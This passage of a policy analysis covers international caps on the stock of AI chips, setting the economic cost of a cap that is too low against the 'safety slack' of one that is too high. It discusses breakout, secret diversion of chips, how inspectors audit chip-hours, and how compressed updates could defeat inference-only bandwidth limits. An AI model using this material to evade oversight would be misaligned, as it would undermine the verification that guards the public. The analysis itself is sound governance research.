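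The customers willing to pay the most for scarce chips may not be those whose work has the most social value. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers of the routing service OpenRouter paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimization, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Translation and legal work probably run on smaller models that need fewer chips per token, so those customers may pay just as much per chip-hour. Even so, a government may not want customers doing search engine optimization to outbid those doing legal work, and could reserve some capacity for uses it cares about.

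Customers can correct a bad quota by trading if they can resell what it covers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a 2026 paper on the pricing of language models, points out that tokens can't be stored or resold. Chip time can be resold, and SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. A government that has to ration would therefore do less damage by rationing chip-hours and allowing subletting than by rationing tokens.

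### How far prices rise

Let *r* be demand at the uncapped price divided by the capacity available under the cap. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, use shrinks by a factor of *p*ᵉ when the price rises by a factor of *p*. Use has to shrink by a factor of *r*, so

price under the cap ÷ uncapped price = *r*^(1/*e*)

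In the worked example, a cap of 40 million leaves 32 million for inference. If demand doubled each year for three years, inference would need 96 million, which gives *r* = 3. A forecast error could leave a more generous cap about as short. If governments allowed for three years of doubling but demand tripled each year, *r* would be about 3.4.

With *r* = 3, the price rises ninefold at *e* = 0.5, threefold at *e* = 1 and about 1.7-fold at *e* = 2. The price has to rise until enough users cut back, so it rises much further when most of them depend on AI than when they can easily do without some of it.

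### Lost value and money that changes hands

When a cap set too low raises prices, some users stop buying chips, and the world loses the value those users would have got beyond what the chips cost to provide. The remaining users pay more for the same chips. This extra money goes to whoever controls the chips, so it is a loss to users but not to the world as a whole.

Suppose users would spend $500 billion a year on inference chips without a cap, each chip costs the same to provide at any quantity, and *e* = 1. With *r* = 3, the cap eliminates two thirds of this use. Users would have paid up to $549 billion for it (500 × ln 3), and providing it would have cost $333 billion, so the lost value is about $216 billion a year. The remaining third costs $167 billion to provide, but users pay $500 billion for it at the tripled price, so chip holders gain $333 billion from the scarcity.

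The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. All the amounts are illustrative.

| With *r* = 3 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, as a multiple of the uncapped price | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Value lost per year ($ billion) | 667 | 216 | 89 |
| Transfer to chip holders per year ($ billion) | 1,333 | 333 | 122 |
| Total that users pay per year ($ billion) | 1,500 | 500 | 289 |

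The figures apply if chips go to the buyers willing to pay the most. If chips were allocated by lottery instead, the loss at *e* = 2 would be $333 billion rather than $89 billion, because many high-value uses would lose out to low-value ones.

A small shortfall causes little loss, because the first uses to go are worth barely more than they cost. At *e* = 1, the loss is about $8 billion a year when demand exceeds the cap by 20%, $36 billion at 50% and $97 billion at 100%. Under a fixed cap, however, the shortfall keeps growing for as long as demand does.

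The $500 billion is a round number, and the results scale with it. At $2 an hour, the 96 million H100-equivalents in the example would cost $1.7 trillion a year, or about $770 billion if chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. Assuming constant cost probably overstates the loss, since tripling the number of chips would raise the price of memory and other scarce parts. The calculation also leaves out the harm that the cap is meant to prevent.

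The gain from scarcity sometimes goes to the company leasing the chips rather than to their owner. An AI developer with a five-year lease at a fixed rent keeps the gain until the lease ends. SemiAnalysis expects the rental companies with the shortest contracts to profit first, because they can charge the higher price sooner.

### What is known about elasticity

The loss at *e* = 0.5 is more than seven times the loss at *e* = 2, so the elasticity matters, but nobody seems to have measured it for the whole market. Demirer and colleagues have done the most careful study of a narrower question. Several companies often serve the same open model at different prices, so the researchers used 32,539 observations from OpenRouter to compare how many tokens each company served per day as those prices changed.

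The first estimate, 0.55, controls only for the date and for features such as speed. It is probably too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing companies that serve the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also controls for lasting differences between the companies and for each model's daily ups and downs, is 1.11, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi ran separate regressions on OpenRouter data and also got "almost exactly one", but found that price explained only 18% of the variation in a model's token volume.

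These elasticity estimates mostly measure switching. A customer whose provider raises its price can move to another company that serves the same model, and OpenRouter makes some of these switches automatically. Under a binding cap, every provider runs short at once, so customers can't escape the shortage by switching. Demirer and colleagues say that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller than their estimates.

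From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter customers got discounts on two new OpenAI models, about 60% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 90% for GPT-5.6 Luna during most of the period. Daily token use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The discounts may not have caused all of that growth, but if they did, the price elasticities of demand were about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

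The discounts can't have caused all of the growth in use. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use would have grown anyway. When the discounts ended, the price of each model doubled, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. OpenRouter says about three quarters of the models' gain in market share came from other AI companies, but this doesn't show how much of the use was new, because shares always add up to 100% and most of the other companies' token counts rose too.

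The elasticity of demand for chips can also differ from that for tokens. Chips are only part of what a token costs. If they make up half the price and other costs stay fixed, chip rents must rise fivefold to triple the token price. But a customer who moves from a large model to a small one can buy the same number of tokens and use far fewer chips. This matters because models vary widely, and Demirer and colleagues found that the most expensive tenth cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth. The first effect makes demand for chips less elastic than demand for tokens and the second makes it more elastic, and it isn't clear which is larger.

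Demirer and colleagues suggest that firms take a while to decide how much AI to use, so a price change affects demand more over several years than over several days. But *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), which proposes a futures contract for tokens, argues that demand will become less elastic as more companies build AI into their products, or into robots and medical equipment, because they can't stop using it as easily as developers who are just trying things out. This argument is reasonable, but the paper offers no measurements to support it.

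A sensible range for sizing a cap is 0.5 to 1 for the first year of a shortfall and perhaps 1 to 1.5 once users have had several years to adjust. These figures are a judgment based on evidence that mostly measures something else.

### The shortage of 2026

Chips were scarce in 2026 even without a cap, which gives some idea of what a shortfall looks like. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent chips or rent them out. By its index, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then on-demand chips of every type had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some were bidding $14 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200 on Amazon's spot market. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells data on them, so it benefits from interest in this market, but other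 sources also report steep increases.

When chips became scarce, customers with on-demand chips kept them because they might not get them back, and AI companies renewed their leases on older clusters. SemiAnalysis also describes rental companies hurrying to buy hardware before prices rose further, which made the shortage worse. A cap would probably cause a similar rush as the stock of chips approached the limit.

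Memory was a large part of the problem. SemiAnalysis estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were about four and five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in their parts costs, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers. The list price of one Nvidia workstation chip rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

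Companies that already owned chips had a cost advantage. Matsuoka compares the cost of moving a petabyte of data out of a chip's memory, which is most of the work in generating tokens. In 2026, this cost about $0.054 for an owner of paid-off H100s and $0.174, or 3.2 times as much, for a company buying new chips at that year's prices. CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, told the New Indian Express that it had bought much of its stock before the surge and could pass the savings on to customers. It still expected cloud prices in India to rise 15–20% over the following 12 to 18 months.

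Chip rents were still rising in the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, based on published data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The level of rents is less certain. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

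We can roughly estimate the size of this shortage by running the price rule backwards. With an elasticity between 0.5 and 1, the 35% increase for the H100 implies that demand at January's rents was 16–35% above supply. The 120% increase for the B200 implies 48–120%. By this measure the shortage was much milder than the *r* = 3 of the worked example, and it happened while the stock was still growing quickly. High rents in 2026 gave factories a reason to make more chips, but a binding cap would prevent those chips from being added to the stock.

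The newest rental prices also matter for how a cap should count chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" prices for 28 November of $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $6.88 for an H200. Both chips count as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 has more and faster memory and, if these prices are right, rents for 2.3 times as much. Owners under a cap would replace H100s with H200s wherever they could, which would ease the shortfall without using any more of the allowance.

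Customers felt the shortage in other ways too. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their prices, rate limits and usage policies, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Prices rose for some of the most advanced models. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 5 (Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*, 2026). Fable 5 was also a new model at the top of the range, so scarcity can't explain the whole difference.

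The closest thing to a binding national cap is the American limit on China's access to advanced chips. In November, EconoTimes reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI might not release its GLM-5.5 model, expected that month, until 2027. It also reported that the gap between releases at Z.AI's rival Moonshot AI could grow from six months to a year or more. These delays are predictions, and they concern developing new models more than using existing ones.

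### Estimates of what limiting AI would cost

Few people have tried to estimate the financial cost of an international limit on AI. The most detailed attempt is Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post written to help protect a portfolio of AI stocks and to predict how strong the opposition to a pause would be. The post assumes that an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, cutting spending on training by 90% and slowing progress by a factor of five. In the median result, the S&P 500 falls 27.8% immediately and is still down 17.6% a year later.

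Companies that develop the most advanced AI models lose 69% of their value, chip makers lose 56% and the large cloud companies lose 34%. Companies outside AI lose 12% but have recovered almost all of it after a year.

These results depend heavily on what would happen without a pause. In the assumed no-pause scenario, markets in 2028 expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040, roughly ten times the usual rate, and AI revenue grows from $570 billion in 2026 to $200 trillion. With a pause, followed by regulation that halves the rate of progress, revenue reaches only $26 trillion. Nearly all of this gap opens after the pause ends, which is why a four-year pause lowers the index by only about two percentage points more than a one-year pause. If AI is less central to growth and depends less on new training runs, the immediate fall in the index shrinks to 18.9%. Under the opposite assumptions,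 it grows to 35.9%.

The model's output lists an $840 trillion loss in the AI sector's market value, which is hard to believe because it is more than eleven times its value for the entire index, $72 trillion. The sector losses add up correctly to $20 trillion, so the mistake may not affect them.

A fall in share prices is also a poor measure of economic loss. One commenter on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objects that it seems to confuse the market with the economy, and that money leaving AI stocks moves into the next best investment. The scarcity calculation also shows that a low stock cap would affect companies differently from a pause on training. Under a pause, developers no longer need many of their chips, so computing gets cheaper and cloud companies lose income. A low cap makes computing more expensive, which benefits companies that already own chips. Chip makers would lose sales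 either way, but cloud companies could plausibly gain for as long as the cap held.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post that favors a US-China agreement to limit new data centers, claims that a slowdown would be good for every AI company. It argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so a limit would let revenue catch up while companies spent less on growth. The post still expects a stock market correction. Its claim about adoption fits poorly with the sold-out data centers of 2026, though a minority of heavy users can buy up all the chips while most businesses hardly use AI.

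*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stopping AI would mean giving up nearly all future growth, and compares it to pausing electricity in 1880. The argument relies on simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labor raises growth by a factor of ten or more. If those models are right, the conclusion follows. But a cap that leaves existing models running would give up less growth than a ban, and the argument concerns AI that can do most human work.

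So far, the measurable effects on the economy are much smaller. Fewer than a quarter of American firms used AI in the Census Bureau's 2026 survey. Even the $570 billion in AI revenue that Bayesian Investor assumes for 2026 is only about half a percent of world output. SemiAnalysis says that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost. If all $570 billion earned that return, the benefits would be worth about 2–5% of world output each year, which economists would probably notice. Returns are probably that high for some software teams and much lower for the average buyer.

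Most users also don't seem to need the best models. In December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored below about 0.6 on a standard index of model ability, while the best model scored above 0.7. A limit that stopped new models but left enough chips to run existing ones would therefore harm current users fairly little. A low stock cap would harm them more, because it would limit how they already use AI. The very large estimates are of growth that AI may produce later, and a negotiator who accepts them has a strong reason to avoid a permanently low cap.

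### What would soften or worsen a shortfall

More efficient software would let the same chips serve more people. For example, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026 and credited its larger Sol model with helping to make inference cheaper (Willison 2026). Users could also move some work to their own machines, since compressed versions of strong open models already run on high-end workstations, according to Matsuoka. Companies that had built data centers for chips they could no longer install would lose much of that investment, in addition to the losses calculated above.

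### Why members might leave

A low cap makes extra chips very profitable. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to own and run and, at an elasticity (*e*) of 1, the cap triples the rent to $6. One additional H100 then earns $4 an hour above its full cost, or about $35,000 a year, which is more than its purchase price. At *e* = 0.5, the rent is $18 and the extra profit is about $140,000 a year. A permit for one more chip would sell for roughly the extra profit it allowed, and the cap could be adjusted in response to that price. Without permits for sale, anyone who hid chips from inspectors or left the agreement could earn the same profit. A country that left and installed a million chips would make about $35 billion a year at *e* = 1, if the added chips didn't lower the rent.

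The cost of staying in the agreement would also differ greatly between countries. Suppose American users account for 40% of demand and the scarcity gain stays in the country where the chips are. The United States has 72% of capacity. With *r* = 3 and *e* = 1, Americans lose $86 billion of value and pay $133 billion of the transfer, but American chip holders collect $240 billion. The United States comes out about $20 billion a year ahead, while the rest of the world loses about $236 billion.

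A low cap would give countries that own few chips the strongest reason to leave the agreement. Most of them would gain little by leaving, because they can't make advanced chips and the remaining members could refuse to sell them any. China is the main exception, since it makes some of its own and could expand production. The others would more likely demand a larger share or a higher cap, and could threaten to stop cooperating with inspections if refused.

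The cap would also create pressure inside the United States, because chip holders would gain while ordinary customers paid more and chip makers lost sales. Bayesian Investor expects the economic impact of a pause to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken it, and voters worried about their jobs to resist that. Under a stock cap, the pressure to weaken it would probably grow relative to the resistance. Job losses might still be the larger concern in the first year, but after three years of growing demand, a government would find a tripled price much harder to defend.

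## What happens when the cap is set too high

Governments could avoid a shortfall by setting the cap well above the demand they expect. But this creates safety slack, which is capacity the cap allows beyond what permitted uses need. That capacity could go to dangerous uses. Suppose governments choose the worked example's cap of 104 million H100-equivalents because they expect inference to double every year for three years, but it grows only 1.5-fold a year. Permitted uses then need 48.5 million in the third year, leaving slack of 55.5 million, nearly three times the whole stock at the start.

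Much of this slack would go unused, because companies rarely buy chips that earn them nothing. But a government planning to break the agreement could legally acquire chips up to its full allowance, and inspectors would have no grounds to object until it misused them.

Some chips sit idle even when the cap matches demand exactly, because providers own enough for their busiest hours. If the example's 12 million inference chips followed the same daily pattern as DeepSeek's servers, an average of 2.2 million would be idle over the day.

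The argument that slack is dangerous has three premises:

1. Most chips that serve users can also train models, or run AI systems that do AI research.
2. A company or government can divert permitted chips to those uses.
3. More chips make the diversion faster or more productive.

### Can chips that serve users do the dangerous work?

In most cases, developers can also train models on chips bought for inference. DeepSeek already trains at night on servers that answer users by day. The main obstacle is the network between chips. In a training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a small group of chips can answer a user on its own. A data center built only for inference may therefore lack the fast links that training needs.

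Having chips spread across many sites is probably becoming less of an obstacle to large training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work together on a single run. They warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

AI research by agents needs no conversion, because agents run as inference. If a server of eight H100s runs 28 agents, as in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, 1% of a stock of 20 million chips could run 700,000 agents at once. The most advanced models are much larger, so the real number might be a tenth of that or less.

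Even 70,000 AI agents would be a lot compared with the number of human researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. The comparison matters only if the agents can do research without much human help, and how far current models can do so is disputed.

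### How someone could divert chips

Breakout means using permitted chips for prohibited AI development before others can respond. A government could do this openly by leaving the agreement and ordering companies to switch their chips to training. Developers already move chips between serving customers and doing research within days or hours, so they could carry out the order quickly.

Secret diversion is harder, but it needs only a small share of the stock. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project proposes a US-China deal to slow AI development, estimates that about 99% of AI computing capacity sits in large data centers that countries could declare to each other (podcast interview, summarized in Rodriguez and Cox 2026). If the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 1% is 200,000. Those chips have many owners and would be hard to gather in one project. But smugglers have probably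 already moved more than that into China, though they faced export controls rather than an inspection system.

A company could also run forbidden work inside a declared site. Scher and Thiergart describe a safeguard in which owners record what each chip does and inspectors re-run samples of the work. The owner must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run. Inspectors could also try to infer the work from a chip's power use, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a state were trying to fool the inspectors.

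If inspectors can account for 99% of chip-hours, the remaining 1% is equivalent to 200,000 chips under a cap of 20 million and about a million under a cap of 104 million. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A higher cap therefore requires more accurate inspection to keep the risk the same.

One argument for a high cap comes from the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) until 2040 while the world's chip stock keeps growing. One participant points out that a secret project with 100,000 chips gains little advantage when legal projects have far more. Another replies that the secret project could build a better model and then seize a few percent of the legal chips to run it.

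The first argument works in *AI 2040* because legal AI systems keep improving in that scenario. It is weaker if the agreement freezes AI development, as the worked example assumes, because legal chips would run older models and a secret project with a better model could gain an advantage with much less hardware.

### What 1% of the stock could train

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If 1% of a 20 million stock ran for 100 days at an assumed 40% of that speed, the total would be

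200,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ operations

That is above the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025. Developers have probably done larger runs since then.

A cap low enough to prevent a run of this size would also prevent most ordinary use, and companies and their customers would tolerate only a much higher one. The illustrative chatbot service for a billion users needed 234,000 H100-equivalents, more than the run would use. The cap would have to be about 55,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of the example's stock, for the run to take a full year even if it used every chip in the world.

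A stock cap does limit much larger runs. The table shows how long a run would take if every chip under the cap worked on it at 40% of full speed. These times are lower bounds, because no country holds all the chips and no network connects them. The caps come from the worked example, and the two larger runs are illustrative.

| Size of run (operations) | Cap of 20 million | Cap of 104 million | Cap of 332 million |
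|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10²⁶ | 1 day | 5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 7 × 10²⁸ | 100 days | 19 days | 6 days |
| 7 × 10³⁰ | 27 years | 5.3 years | 1.6 years |

How much the height of the cap matters therefore depends on how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, which nobody knows, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If 7 × 10²⁶ operations are enough, all three caps are too high, and choosing the lowest gains less than a day. If it takes 7 × 10³⁰, other countries would have decades to respond under the lowest cap and less than two years under the highest.

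A cap could also slow the research that makes training more efficient, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Another participant in the *AI 2040* discussion would rely mainly on a tight limit on the chip supply and leave research legal. They expect this to gain 15 to 30 years "in many" cases, but give no calculation.

### An agreement that bans large runs and leaves the chips in place

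A stock cap can't stop a large training run by itself, so some proposals limit training directly. The most detailed is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also track new chips from the factory onward and let existing chips keep running existing models.

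These limits are far below the size of recent training runs. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a company could keep running it but couldn't train a similar model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they think the harm from setting it too high would be enormous.

The agreement would also ban any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A single cluster is therefore not much of a threat, but 18 working together could reach 10²⁴ in about 100 days if the connections between them didn't slow them down. The 16-chip limit works only if inspectors can also find small clusters that cooperate.

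Leaving the chips in place makes it quicker for a country to break out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that a country could do this and build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue to use today's AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

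That optimism depends on how quickly other countries can act. In the example, the United States holds about 14.4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. In principle, those chips could complete a run of 7 × 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half. Connecting them and preparing the run would take much longer, probably weeks or months, and the best chance to detect a breakout may come during that preparation.

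Scher and colleagues also admit that if somebody has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when it runs, or that can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. This limit of their agreement matters a great deal for the size of a cap, because useful headroom would then be hard to tell apart from safety slack. The same chips running the same model could help a customer or do dangerous research.

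### Would a larger stock make a later race faster?

The chips an agreement allows will still exist if the agreement collapses, even if nobody cheats while it lasts. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, raises this objection to the plan in *AI 2040*. Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same research even faster. The plan pauses software progress just before this could happen, but the stock of chips keeps growing. Davidson compares the extra chips to dry tinder piled inside a city that has stopped a fire at its gates.

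The AI Futures Project estimates that having ten times as many chips would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In its scenario, the stock of chips grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson calculates that an explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040, so one that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 or a single day in 2040.

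The caps in the worked example allow much less growth. The same rule can be written as

speed-up = (stock at breakdown ÷ stock at the start)^0.7

The next table applies it to an agreement that starts with 20 million chips and breaks down when the stock has reached the cap.

| Cap (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in the stock | Speed-up | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
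| 40 | 2-fold | 1.6 | 7.4 months |
| 104 | 5.2-fold | 3.2 | 3.8 months |
| 332 | 16.6-fold | 7.1 | 1.7 months |

A cap with headroom for three years of doubling would therefore shorten a later race from a year to about four months. That is a serious loss of time, but four months is still far longer than the single day Davidson warns about.

The largest speed-ups are also doubtful because some research takes time no matter how many chips are available. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips can't make the result arrive sooner. Fitting a year of research into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay. A threefold speed-up leaves much more room for such delays, so this objection gives less reason to lower the estimates in the table.

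Bayesian Investor questions whether speed is a major cause of the risk. On this view, the outcome depends more on how much researchers know about alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) when the race begins. That knowledge should grow while the agreement lasts, which would offset at least some of the danger from the extra chips. People and AI systems would also have some influence over the speed, so the race wouldn't automatically go as fast as the chips allowed.

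This reply is more convincing for a modest cap than for the growth in *AI 2040*. In four months, researchers could still apply what they had learned and stop to investigate a worrying result, but they would have little time to do either in a day. The reply also assumes that alignment research makes progress under the agreement, which a cap doesn't guarantee.

How much the speed matters also depends on how dangerous a race would have been without the agreement. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to end in human extinction, a faster one can't be much worse. If the risk is only about 10%, partly because a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion, then adding chips could raise that risk a lot.

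Kokotajlo agrees that if the deal broke down, the race that followed could involve 10 to 100 times more computing capacity. He says countries should then destroy the data centers built since the deal, which would return everyone roughly to where they started. In *AI 2040*, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada.

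Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Detecting a violation could take days, and by then the violator might have copied its new model to safety. The other side would also lose its own data centers, so it might prefer to join the race.

The worked example suggests this problem gets worse as the headroom becomes more useful. In the third year, 84 million of the 104 million chips would be new, and inference would be using 96 million. Destroying the new chips would cut inference by at least 79%, even if all the remaining chips served users. A government might threaten this in the first year, but it would be much harder to carry out once hospitals and businesses relied on those chips.

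Davidson leans towards freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. His best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later, although it takes time, but removing excess chips would mean destroying equipment that people value. He concedes that hardware growth is probably safer in one respect, since developers could run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Improved software is also easier for secret projects to steal. He is sympathetic to the *AI 2040* plan overall.

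### Why a constant stock doesn't keep the risk constant

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation required falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that it halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

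The table shows how many chips it would take to match what 200,000 chips can train today in 100 days, if progress continues at these rates.

| Years from now | 1.8-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 5.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 110,000 | 67,000 | 38,000 |
| 3 | 34,000 | 7,400 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 820 | 49 |

At the central rate, a project that needs 1% of the stock today would need 0.04% of it in three years. To keep the stock's training potential constant, governments would have to cut the stock by two thirds every year, leaving about 740,000 H100-equivalents after three years. Permitted uses in the worked example would need 104 million by then.

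The long-range figures are uncertain. The estimate is based on progress made while companies were spending heavily on research, and a cap would probably slow that progress. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is even roughly right, a few dozen or a few hundred chips could do less than the table suggests.

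Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery would immediately cut the number of chips needed from 200,000 to about 28,000, perhaps before inspectors had heard of it. Under *AI 2040*, researchers publish new techniques but governments forbid companies to use the dangerous ones. Davidson warns that this could lead to another kind of jump, because a country leaving the agreement could adopt all the forbidden techniques at once.

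Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as training, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. If that requirement fell by a factor of 3 a year, their limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

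The same research often also reduces the computation needed for inference. If an unexpected improvement halves the computation per token and users don't double their use in response, permitted uses need fewer chips than forecast. A fixed cap then leaves more spare chips, and each of them may also be more dangerous.

### Chips that can only run inference

The conflict between headroom and slack would be much smaller if most chips could serve users but couldn't train models. In the worked example, inference needs 96 million H100-equivalents after three years and other permitted uses need 8 million. Governments could then cap general chips at 8 million and set a generous limit for inference-only chips.

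*AI 2040* includes a similar idea for consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, governments might cap ordinary consumer chips but not those redesigned to prevent AI training.

It is difficult to limit a chip to inference by restricting its arithmetic, because training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Restricting communication between chips looks more promising. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text but not the updates that groups must exchange to train a model together.

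A rough calculation shows why this could work. In the chatbot example, each H100 generates about 990 tokens a second, so 128 of them generate about 127,000. At an assumed four bytes per token, the group needs to send out only half a megabyte a second. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at that rate would take 4.6 days, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

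A group of 128 H100s working alone would need over seven months to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. But developers can compress the updates that groups exchange during training, or exchange them less often. If they reduced this traffic 500-fold, each exchange would take about 13 minutes, and training across groups might become practical. Governments would have to allow much faster links for services that generate video, because video takes far more data than text.

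Inference-only chips raise a larger doubt, because inference is part of modern training. With the efficiencies assumed earlier, generating the model's attempts at tasks takes about 57% of the chip time in reinforcement learning. Inference-only chips could do all of that work and send the text to a smaller number of general chips. With enough of them, a secret project could finish this training about 2.3 times as fast as it could with its general chips alone. Inference-only chips could also run agents that do AI research, and restricting chips to inference would not prevent anyone from running a model that is dangerous to run at all.

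These chips would therefore make large conventional training runs harder without making the rest of the stock safe. For now, that could still justify a higher limit for them than for general chips. The case for a higher limit would weaken as AI agents take over more of the research, and a government that already fears dangerous inference would have little reason to treat the two kinds of chip differently.

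The technology is also not ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart listed inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development had to start early, and said that most of the approaches in their report needed years of work. But they estimated that engineers could design and test a version of one related device in less than two years. This device is a tamper-resistant processor that is added to existing chips and controls which other chips they can communicate with. In July 2026, Kokotajlo was still urging engineers to build kits that would convert existing chips to inference only.

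Without such kits, the delay matters because the stock grows quickly. Suppose that, in the worked example, factories could switch entirely to inference-only chips after two years. There would be 56 million general chips by then. In the third year, only 48 million of the 104 million chips would be inference-only. If chips last five years, the last general chips would retire in the seventh year. Until then, negotiators would have to assume that much of the stock could still train a model.

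## Fixed caps compared with scheduled increases

A fixed cap stays at one number until the parties agree to change it. With scheduled increases, the cap rises by amounts and on dates that the parties set when they sign. Unlike caps that adjust to evidence, neither depends on a price index or a safety finding.

The two designs differ most when governments can't agree on what to do next. Deadlock keeps the stock of chips where it is under a fixed cap, but lets it keep growing under a schedule. The choice therefore depends largely on whether governments that want more AI should have to win agreement to raise the cap, or governments that want less should have to win agreement to stop the increases.

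### The case for one fixed number

A fixed cap would be easier for inspectors to check. If the worked example's cap of 40 million H100-equivalents is full and chips last five years, owners need only 8 million replacements a year, so factory output far above that would be a warning sign. If the cap instead doubled every year, the stock could legally grow by 80 million in the third year. Diverting 1% of that year's new chips would yield more than 800,000 chips, compared with 80,000 a year under the fixed cap.

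A full cap gives owners a reason to hide old chips. They would have to scrap 8 million a year when scarcity had raised the rent each chip could earn, so inspectors would need to monitor scrapyards as closely as factories.

A fixed cap is also easy to defend politically, because legislators know what they are ratifying and no government can demand a bigger share each year in return for its consent. A fixed cap also addresses the objection, published by Forethought, that a growing stock of chips would speed up any later race.

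Some participants in the online discussion of *AI 2040* prefer limits on hardware because they expect governments to be bad at restraining research. One of them thinks regulators could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and that the companies and countries most willing to skirt the rules would gain an advantage. This participant trusts governments to control chips, factories and the machines that print circuits much more competently, because these are physical objects.

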